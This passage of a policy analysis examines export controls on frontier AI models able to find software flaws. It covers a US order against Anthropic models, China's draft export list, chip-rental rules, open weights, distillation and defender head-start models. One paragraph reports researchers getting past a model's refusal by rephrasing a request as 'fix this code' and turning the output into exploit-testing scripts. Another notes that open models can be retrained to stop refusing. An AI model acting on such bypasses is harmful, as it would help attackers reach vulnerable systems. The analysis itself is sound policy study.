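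The argument has two problems. First, Lutnick cited the 2018 export act, which has no Berman Amendment, so the argument would matter mainly if the government relied instead on its sanctions power. Second, the Treasury's exemption covers materials that already exist, but a model writes most of its answers on request. The model itself existed beforehand, but customers never receive it.

A First Amendment challenge would probably be stronger if it defended access to the model's answers rather than to the model itself. In *Bernstein* and *Junger*, judges protected source code because programmers read it and use it to communicate. Nobody reads a model's weights that way, but people do read its answers, and Americans have an interest in receiving them. The government would reply, as it did about encryption, that it was restricting what the software could do, not the ideas it expressed. A court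 would then have to decide whether a worldwide ban was a reasonable response to a hacking risk when most of what it stopped had nothing to do with hacking.

### Objections from security professionals and Congress

More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the restrictions. Two days later the letter had more than 125 signatures, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories included Moussouris, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos and Vinh Nguyen, a former AI officer at the NSA. They complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders".

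This was literally true of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to partners who were using it for defence. The order took it from them because of a reported weakness in the safeguards of Fable 5, a different product. The signatories had an interest in getting the models back, and few of them are likely to have read Amazon's report, but they knew without it what their own teams had lost.

The four House members asked Lutnick twelve questions, including whether other models had the same ability, whether Commerce had tested them against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. An administration official had already told Axios that other models were not a threat because none had reached the level of Mythos. That comment explains why the government singled out Anthropic's models, but not why it acted over a result that weaker models could reproduce.

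Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, answered some of these points at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said no interagency review had taken place and the law did not require one, because the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but don't have to approve an is-informed letter. That may be correct for such letters in general, but the House members had asked about the separate process for emerging technologies, which his answer doesn't address.

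Kessler also denied that a complaint by Amazon had led to the order. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, which he attributed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce. Officials had tested Fable 5 before its release, so they may well have had an evaluation to use. But the letter came less than a day after Amazon's call, so the call very likely decided at least the timing.

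Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next company cooperate with a voluntary system. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The president had promised developers a voluntary arrangement in the order of 2 June, but Kessler implied that the bureau might restrict the models of companies that stayed out of it.

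### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, so the court challenge came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the government had exceeded its powers under both the export act and the emergency-powers act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026).

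Legion's lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Shutzer, one of those lawyers, said the case "was never just about Legion", but Legion had little left to ask the court for once it had access again. The court therefore never decided whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it.

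## China's draft list, open-weight models and remote access, 2026

In October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed to ban or restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including large models. Foreigners' ordinary use of Chinese models over the internet generally wouldn't count as an export. The proposal would also make it easy for companies to keep releasing open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

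### What Announcement No. 48 requires

China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) published the proposal on 16 October as Announcement No. 48. It would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports: 23 in AI, five in biomedicine and 12 in solar power. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted. Companies could not export the prohibited technologies and would need a licence to export the restricted ones.

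The ministries took comments until 15 November, but a registration requirement applied from the first day. Anyone exporting one of the 40 technologies must register the export with the commerce ministry beforehand, or late if the export had already begun. The requirement applies when a company sells the technology to a foreigner, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The company must state the recipient, country, purpose and expected price. The requirement ends when the revised catalogue takes effect, for which the announcement gives no date.

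The case of Manus, a Chinese start-up known for an AI agent that carries out tasks by itself, probably influenced the rule on foreign ownership. Rong (2026) recounts in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese officials blocked the sale in April 2026. The government was therefore worried about losing technology to American companies as well as about misuse.

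Within a week of the announcement, *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then released models openly and licensed them abroad. Neither company immediately replied to questions, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). "Cleared" in that title may be too strong, since the announcement tells companies to register but doesn't tell them to wait for approval.

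### Malicious code and flaw-finding

Two of the proposed entries concern hacking directly. The ministries would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code or mutate it so that security software doesn't recognise it. They would restrict, but not prohibit, exports of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) printed in full the answers of a ministry spokesman, who said attackers could use the malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that it was especially dangerous in the hands of non-state groups.

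The distinction is partly sensible, because defenders need to find flaws and seldom need to disguise malware. But like the Wassenaar entries on intrusion software, it is hard to apply to a tool that writes an exploit to prove a flaw is real, since that tool both finds flaws and produces attack code. The Wassenaar text probably does not cover a fuzzer that finds crashes but writes no exploits, whereas the Chinese draft would restrict even flaw-finding if AI does it. That fits China's 2021 rule, which already bars researchers from sending details of most unpublished flaws abroad.

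The boundary is even harder to draw for a general-purpose model, because the same weights can find a flaw, write an exploit for it and translate ordinary text. Exporters have to decide for themselves whether they must register. A company could reasonably argue that its model doesn't count as "malicious code generation technology" merely because a customer might use it to produce malicious code. If the ministries disagreed, the prohibition would cover most strong coding models, which is hard to reconcile with their assurance that nearly all AI technology will remain freely exportable.

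### Which models would need a licence

The draft sorts models first by their training data. Regardless of model size, it would prohibit exports of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data". Chinese law uses both categories for information that matters to national security.

For the core technology of large models, Rong reports three further tests, any one of which is enough to make it restricted:

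- training took at least 10^26 operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, another name for its weights;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

The first limit is the same as in the American rule on model weights that the Trump administration withdrew. The second covers models that the first would miss, because many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and the usual estimate of training operations counts only the weights in use. Suppose a model has 2 trillion weights, uses 50 billion for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens. The estimate is six times 50 billion times 30 trillion, or 9 × 10^24 operations, which is less than a tenth of the first limit, but the model still meets the second.

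The ranking test adjusts automatically because a model drops out once ten better ones exist. It is also the least predictable test for developers, who can count operations and weights before training starts but can't know what competitors will release. Leaderboards also differ, so a model may rank eighth on one and fourteenth on another.

Rong applied the tests to four Chinese models:

| Model | Parameters | Likely effect of the draft |
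|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | In the top ten, but exempt because its weights are public |
| Kimi K3 | Over 2 trillion | Open version exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Over 2 trillion | Open version exempt |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion | Restricted, because its weights are not public |

The draft list has separate tests for agents. An agent technology would be restricted if, for example, it can break a job into a chain of 20 or more steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of the steps. It would also be restricted if it can choose correctly among 200 or more outside tools 90% of the time. The results depend on which jobs the tester sets, so a company that wanted to stay below the limits could choose hard ones.

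### Hosted access and open releases

The ministry counts a transfer as an export if it moves restricted technology out of China. Suppose a bank in São Paulo wants to use Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. If the bank sends questions to the model over the internet, Baidu has exported nothing. If Baidu installs the model on the bank's servers, it has made an export and needs a licence. If Baidu puts the model in its own cloud in Brazil, that is also an export, but the ministry considers the risk more manageable and may grant the licence automatically.

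So the ministry's controls depend on who holds the model, while the American commerce secretary's June order depended on who used it. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access, partly because of concern about American models like Mythos. By October they had settled for something much narrower. Yuyuan Tantian said companies had raised many concerns in meetings on the draft, and that the ministries had taken them into account. Chinese developers sell access abroad, often at lower prices than their American competitors, and stood to lose a lot of business if foreign access was restricted.

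The choice leaves a gap if the aim is to keep attack tools from criminals, who can get malicious code from a hosted model without possessing it. The spokesman's assurance on hosted access covers "restricted" models, so the ministry could still treat prohibited models differently. If it does not, it is relying on the companies, or on other Chinese laws, to stop foreign customers from misusing the models.

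The draft is almost as lenient toward open releases. The controls would not cover technology already made public through an open release or an academic paper. A company that wants to publish a restricted model in future would need a licence but would get it automatically, more or less on filing the form. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) makes the same distinction between past and future releases.

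This resembles the American encryption rule of January 2000, which let programmers post source code if they notified the government at the time. The form may matter more in China, because the ministry learns from it which models are about to come out and could stop granting automatic licences more easily than it could repeal an outright exemption. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argued in August that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness against control. He pointed out that Xi Jinping had called for both in the same speech, although most attention went to the line about open source. The October draft fits that reading well, since it favours openness for now but creates paperwork that the government could use to restrict releases later.

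### American rules on rented chips

In the United States, Congress and the Commerce Department have paid more attention to the remote use of chips than to the remote use of models. A Chinese company that can't buy advanced American chips can rent them in a data centre in, say, Malaysia, train a model there and download the weights without bringing any chips into China.

The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce require a licence when a foreigner uses controlled technology over a network in ways that could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Commerce would then still lack clear authority over remote use.

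The November 2026 chip rule gets round this by regulating the chips and the people who supply or run them. The Bureau of Industry and Security already required a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. The rule extends that requirement to data centres that rent such companies a significant amount of computing power. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

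Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 15,800 units. A data centre therefore reaches the threshold when it rents about 760 of these chips to Chinese companies.

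That is low for training, since 760 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. Finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 of them, or the permitted amount in nearly 40 separate data centres. The rule counts data centres together if their networks let them work as one, and training a single model across many sites requires that kind of connection. A company could still divide work that doesn't need the connection, such as small experiments, between sites.

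The threshold restricts the making of new models but has little effect on the use of existing ones. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes up 1.6 terabytes, so holding it requires at least 20 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A group could run it for hacking with far fewer than 760 chips.

The licence requirement also covers chips that are already abroad. A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence even if its chips arrived years ago for another purpose. One that was already doing so has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The bureau is therefore treating a change of customer much like a transfer of goods, even though the chips don't move. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable. A foreign data centre operator may comply anyway,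 because it will want more American chips.

Enforcement depends on data-centre operators knowing who their customers are and who ultimately owns them. Operators must sometimes also know what customers are doing, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos people see. A customer could claim to be training one of these while training something else on the same chips. The bureau also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip rules against countries that tolerate evasion, which suggests it doesn't expect to catch every case itself.

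The rule does not affect a Chinese customer who asks a hosted American model to find a flaw. American export rules now cover in detail who may rent the chips used to train a model, but they have no dedicated entry for the trained model now that the 2025 entry for weights is gone. China is proposing to create such an entry.

### Open-weight releases

The simplest way to get a model across a border is to publish its weights. DeepSeek put the full weights of V4-Pro on Hugging Face, an American website for sharing models, under a licence that lets anyone use, change or resell them. People who download the weights can run the model without an account that the developer could close. A user with enough skill can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

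A government can stop an open-weight model from spreading only before its release. Afterwards, Hugging Face could delete its copy but not the ones people had already downloaded. Beijing has some power over DeepSeek, whose staff and offices are in China, but Washington has much less. It could forbid American companies to host or use Chinese models, but criminals would ignore the ban, and security teams that obeyed it would lose a cheap tool for checking their own code.

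Even a domestic restriction would be awkward under American law. Officials would have to change the exclusion for published information so that it no longer covered model weights, as they did for some encryption software, and would then probably face a free speech challenge.

### Distillation

Even when a developer keeps a model's weights secret, a competitor can train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

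That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach. A limit on each account would annoy customers without stopping the collection, so a provider has to link thousands of accounts by their shared payment details or similar questions. Price is also not much of a barrier for a company that trains large models. At 2,000 tokens per answer and $15 per million tokens, all 16 million answers would cost $480,000.

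A government could require providers to verify large customers and to share information about suspicious accounts, since someone Anthropic blocks may turn to OpenAI. Export law fits poorly because it is unclear whether a model's answers are exports. Under the Chinese draft, an American company could likewise question ERNIE 5.0 over the internet and train on the replies, and the ministry would not count the access as an export of the model.

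Distillation does not give the competitor the original weights. The competitor still needs a capable model of its own to start from and chips to train it on, so the November rule can slow it down. Distillation also copies only what appears in the original model's answers. If a provider's filters reliably block requests for exploits, few exploits will appear in those answers, so better filters should also make hacking ability harder to copy. A distilled model may still improve at ordinary programming, though, which also helps with hacking.

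### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets everything that distillation misses. A 1.6-terabyte model fits on a portable drive, and Peter Williams used such a drive to take exploits from an isolated network at Trenchant. Copying the model over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about three and a half hours.

But the weights' size can also help the defender. If a company limited all outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 10 megabits a second, the same copy would take about 15 days, giving its security staff time to notice. The limit would hardly affect customers, because text answers are tiny. It would not stop an employee from copying the weights onto a drive, so companies also have to control physical access to the machines.

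A licence requirement can make a company meet security conditions before it places model weights in a foreign data centre, but it can't stop a thief. The United States no longer has a licence requirement designed for such transfers. Prosecutors could charge a thief with stealing trade secrets, as they did Williams. The government could also sanction a foreign company that knowingly benefited from the theft, under the law it used against Operation Zero. China also sees itself as a possible victim. Its officials discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times.

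### How far open models trail closed ones

Controls on closed models lose much of their value once an equally capable open-weight model appears. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models of any kind, on average. That December, Britain's AI Security Institute cited outside data that put the gap at four to eight months. Both figures measure general ability rather than hacking and predate Mythos Preview, so they are only a rough guide to the current gap.

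If open-weight models still lag by three to eight months, one as capable as April's Mythos Preview would be due between July and December 2026, and one as capable as November's GPT-6.2 Astra between February and July 2027.

In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a closed model with a three-month lead over open models can handle tasks about 1.6 times as long, and one with an eight-month lead can handle tasks about 3.3 times as long. The newest closed models have improved faster than that, so the difference would be larger if open models have not kept pace.

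The real gap could be longer or shorter than the estimates. Developers sometimes tune their models to well-known tests, which can make an open model look closer to closed models than it is on a messy job like breaking into a network. The estimates also usually count from a closed model's public release, when its developer may already have had it for months. An attacker may not need the best model, though, as the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 showed.

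A control on closed models can therefore delay access to a particular ability by some months, and can do so again with each new generation as long as open-weight models lag behind. The delay helps software companies that patch quickly and customers who install the patches. It is much less help to a hospital that takes a year to update its machines, because by then attackers may have an open-weight model that can find the same flaw.

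## Arguments over whether the earlier cases predict the fate of controls on AI models

Critics of the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models cited encryption as a precedent. Governments had tried to contain it, but programs like PGP spread anyway, and Americans ended up with weaker security. People who favour controls on AI reply that one programmer wrote PGP, whereas only a few companies can build a frontier model, and the leading American ones keep theirs on their own servers. Others accept that the technology will spread despite any control, and ask what defenders can do before then. RAND examined how governments had handled earlier technologies and found no perfect analogue for AI, so each comparison needs to be checked separately.

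### The argument that software controls fail

Katie Moussouris, who helped to renegotiate the Wassenaar text, has been involved in two of these disputes. She has also read the research that alarmed officials in June, and describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked Fable 5 to review open-source code with known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, for security issues, but the model refused. They then asked it to "fix this code" and, with several manual steps, turned its output into scripts that test whether a patch works.

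Moussouris argues that nobody can remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software. She has a good point, since a script that tests a patch has to attempt the attack, just as the mail program's engineers had to run the researcher's picture file. But her argument is against filtering requests, and it doesn't show that checking who makes them is useless.

She argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the encryption rules left browsers with weak ciphers, the 2013 Wassenaar text obstructed people responding to attacks, and over-control "only weakens your own side". "Only" is too strong, because the encryption controls did delay the spread of strong encryption abroad. The Wassenaar text also became much less harmful after she and other negotiators won exemptions for defenders, but that took four years. A frontier model is out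 of date long before then, so a badly drafted control could do all its damage before anyone corrected it.

In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) call the American chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template". They say the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the June order, and they describe the release as a response to it.

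The order may explain how Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2, but the company can't have trained the model in a few days. GLM-5.2 was also not an equal substitute for Mythos Preview. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and Mythos Preview 57.2 on ExploitBench, which the US government uses to test whether models can write working exploits. Shares of traffic depend on price as much as ability, and nobody knows how far Chinese developers would have got with unlimited American chips. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) judged that the chip controls had worked reasonably well so far, but warned that they could backfire.

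Graylin and Rosenwasser are more convincing about trust. Someone who bought an encryption program in 1995 could keep it even if Washington later changed the rules, but a company that builds its product on a hosted model can lose access overnight if Washington orders it cut off. Each such order gives foreign customers a reason to choose a model that no government can switch off.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only when there is something physical to control. Inspectors can track a machine's serial number and visit its buyer, but they have nothing to inspect when a model is hosted, and an American can forward the model's answers to anyone.

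Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans in June, but it cut off every customer in the world within about five hours of receiving the letter, which nobody could have done to PGP. The security company Corgea sees the June order as a repeat of the encryption dispute, but accepts that a hosted model has "a real chokepoint" and that restrictions on one are easier to enforce. Providers can also learn more about their customers. According to ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, Anthropic changed its privacy terms days after the order so that it could ask users to identify themselves, although users can get round such checks through illegal resellers.

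Nationality may be the wrong thing to check. In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Théodore Christakis points out that the order applied to a French engineer defending a hospital but not to an American cybercriminal. The 1990s rules had a similar gap, since they left Americans free to use any encryption at home. Christakis blames the choice of law. Officials seem to have wanted the models withdrawn for everybody, and export control was the only power they could use immediately. If so, export law caused much of what went wrong in June, and a law about dangerous use could avoid those problems. Even Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which calls for governments to abandon export controls that don't work, argues that the firms providing access to models are often the best placed to deal with misuse.

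### Where the encryption comparison misleads

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. When more people encrypt their messages, more people are safer from eavesdroppers, and the main losers are the police and spies who wanted to read those messages. An exploit acts on a computer that may belong to someone else, so if many more people can produce exploits, some will use them to test their own systems and others will use them to break into places like hospitals.

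The best argument against the encryption controls was that they sacrificed the public's security so that the government could keep eavesdropping. That argument doesn't apply to a control meant to prevent break-ins. EFF, which fought the encryption rules in court, now says that depriving the public of the best AI threatens people's rights "without making us any safer". Ordinary users of encryption could fairly say that about the controls of the 1990s, but whether restricting a model that writes exploits makes people safer depends on who would use the model and what they would attack.

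A cipher also lasts longer than an exploit. PGP kept working after it left the United States, so the controls on it had failed permanently. An exploit stops working on each machine whose owner installs the patch. A control on a model that writes exploits can therefore help even if it holds for only a few months, provided that somebody finds and fixes the flaws in that time. But the model will keep its ability to write exploits, and programmers will keep writing code with new flaws for it to find.

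In one respect, controls on AI models are worse than controls on encryption, because denying one person a model can endanger many others. Someone who went without strong encryption mostly endangered their own messages and those of the people they wrote to. But if the maintainer of a popular program goes without a model that could find its flaws, everyone who runs the program stays exposed.

### The argument that frontier models are easier to control

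The usual case for controlling AI through hardware appears in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Training a large model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that is hard to hide because it uses so much power. Governments can keep chips from a buyer because chips are physical objects, and can measure computing power fairly easily. They also have few companies to deal with, since many steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares this with the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control, each of which has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

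*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) concludes that governments should treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that a commercial model already in use is not like enriched uranium. The two claims are compatible, because the first is about chips and the second is about models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that restricting access to trained models is much harder than restricting access to chips. A country needs more uranium for each new bomb, but a developer can copy finished weights like any other file. Chip controls can therefore limit how many groups build a frontier model, but, like the November 2026 rule, they do little to control a model after its release.

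Chips are also harder to track than the uranium comparison suggests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls depend on governments being able to check how buyers use chips after a sale, notice when chips pass through a third country, and stop restricted companies from renting equivalent computing power. The controls don't provide any of these abilities.

After training, control depends on who holds the weights, so Just Security treats the weights and the model's answers as separate problems. A provider that keeps the weights can monitor its customers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that this arrangement also disadvantages honest users, because the provider may see confidential work and can exclude people who can't pay or don't qualify.

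The table compares frontier models with the earlier targets of control.

| | Encryption | Intrusion software | Zero-days | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to produce | Low; one programmer wrote PGP | A company's engineers, plus exploits | About $30,000 in labour for a typical exploit, far more for a phone chain | Very high; thousands of scarce chips |
| Cost to copy | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, but customers often need support | Almost nothing, though wider use risks exposure | Almost nothing, once someone has the weights |
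| Number of holders | Anyone who wanted it | Vendors and their customers, mostly governments | Usually few, until someone reports the flaw | A few companies if closed, anyone if open-weight |
| Foreign substitutes | Hundreds of products, many of them poor | Vendors in several countries | Other flaws in the same product | Chinese models, some months behind |
| Harm to defenders from a control | Weak protection for ordinary users | Delayed research and incident response, before the 2017 exemptions | Slower private reports to software makers | Loss of a tool for finding and fixing flaws |
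| Where a control can act | Products of large software companies | Sales, support and government purchases | Brokers, contractors and government purchases | Chips, the decision to release, and user accounts |

Hosted AI models resemble the encryption that large companies built into popular products, the kind of encryption that the old controls restricted most effectively. Open-weight models resemble free programs like PGP, except that an open-weight model can generate instructions for running it.

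### Whether defenders gain from a delay

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) argues for "differential access", which means giving defenders better access than attackers to AI with strong hacking abilities. It says restrictions are unlikely to hold indefinitely, since attackers can use open models, steal closed ones or build their own. It criticizes developers for putting most of their effort into preventing misuse and too little into getting the tools to defenders.

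*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) explains why a head start for defenders might matter. In its model, a defender must find a flaw, then write, test and release a patch, while an attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. Each step has a fixed chance of success each week, so a step with a 25% chance takes four weeks on average. With the paper's estimates for Mythos Preview, an attacker needs about 7 weeks to find a single flaw and write a working exploit, but a defender using the same AI model needs about 10 weeks to release a patch. Customers then take up to another 9 weeks to install it. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the exploit takes nearly 12 weeks and the patch comes out first.

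On these figures, giving both sides a better model helps defenders very little, but giving it to defenders first helps them a lot. Landolt and colleagues found that the best head start for fixing two flaws was about 168 days, and that it would reduce the frequency of attacks by about a fifth. These estimates are uncertain because the weekly chances came from five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1. Landolt and colleagues also assume that attackers can't get the new ability until its developer releases it, but GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on one simulated attack within weeks.

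Mosk compared 13 firms that had early access under Project Glasswing with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, adding about 36 per firm each month, or roughly 470 a month across all 13. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Disclosures of flaws that could do serious damage rose the most. Some of the benefit reached firms without access, because outside researchers who had worked only on the 13 firms' code began finding more flaws elsewhere.

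The share of the 13 firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, but Mosk found no change in the number exploited relative to large non-Chinese firms. If a firm discloses twice as many flaws and attackers exploit as many as before, the share halves without anyone being safer. The result does show that publishing the extra flaws didn't set off a wave of attacks, which was a reasonable fear, but not that attackers broke into fewer systems.

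It is also unclear how much of the increase came from Mythos. The firms' own teams accounted for only about a third of it, or two fifths on a more generous count, and reports from outsiders, who didn't have the model, roughly tripled. Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms until May, the estimated increase was about 40% and less certain.

Commey adds that a restriction delays only people who have no other way to get a similar model. An intelligence service may steal one or build its own, and a criminal gang may buy access from a reseller. A small hospital can do none of this, so a restriction may hold back the hospital for longer than its attackers. Commey compared four policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access was best in 18% of them, but that share varied from 8% to 32% when Commey narrowed or widened the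 range of assumptions. This kind of comparison can't establish which policy is right, but it does show what a government would need to measure.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer gives its new model only to selected software companies. All of the following are assumptions:

- Attackers get a comparable model after six months. Mosk cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind American ones on hacking tasks.
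- The companies fix 470 extra flaws a month from the first day, which is Mosk's estimate for the 13 firms.
- Customers install each patch two months after its release, close to the 63-day average that Landolt and colleagues use.
- Attackers with a comparable model would have exploited 1.4% of these flaws, the old rate for the 13 firms. AI could well make the real figure higher.

Patches released in the first four months reach customers before attackers get their model, but those released in the last two months don't. The second column shows what happens if a rival releases an equally capable open-weight model halfway through.

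| | Attackers wait six months | Rival model after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Extra flaws fixed before attackers have a comparable model | 2,820 | 1,410 |
| Fixed and installed in time | 1,880 | 470 |
| Fixed but not yet installed | 940 | 940 |
| Exploited flaws avoided, at 1.4% | About 26 | About 7 |

The rival model halves the delay but removes three quarters of the benefit, because installation takes up the first two months of any delay. A delay of two months or less would therefore protect nobody in this example. If only a third of the extra flaws were due to the restricted model, the numbers installed in time would fall to about 630 and 160.

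The release of a rival open model also changes whom the restriction affects. Before then, the restriction holds back both attackers and defenders outside the programme. Afterwards, any attacker able to run the open model can ignore it, while outside defenders who are not allowed to use foreign software, or lack the computers to run the open model, still have access to neither model. Commey argues that control can then be justified only by the misuse it still prevents among less capable attackers. A rival that sold only hosted access, with good safeguards, would change much less.

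In practice nobody knows when a rival will appear. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender finishes installing protection before either a rival model appears or the developer releases its own:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the number of times a year the defender could complete the work, λ is the average number of comparable models that would appear in a year, and τ is the length of the head start in years. A company that takes two months on average has μ = 6. With a six-month head start and a comparable model expected after six months (λ = 2), its chance of finishing in time is about 74%. If the comparable model is expected after three months, the chance falls to 60%. For a hospital that takes a year on average, the chances are 26% and 18%.

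Installing patches faster can protect customers as much as delaying the rival longer. If customers in the worked example installed patches in one month instead of two, the companies would protect them from twice as many flaws (940) before the rival appeared. Delaying the rival by another month would have the same effect, but no government can count on doing that. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep advanced models from bad actors may take money and attention away from upgrading weak systems. In this example, that would do more harm than good, particularly for the hospital that installs patches slowly.
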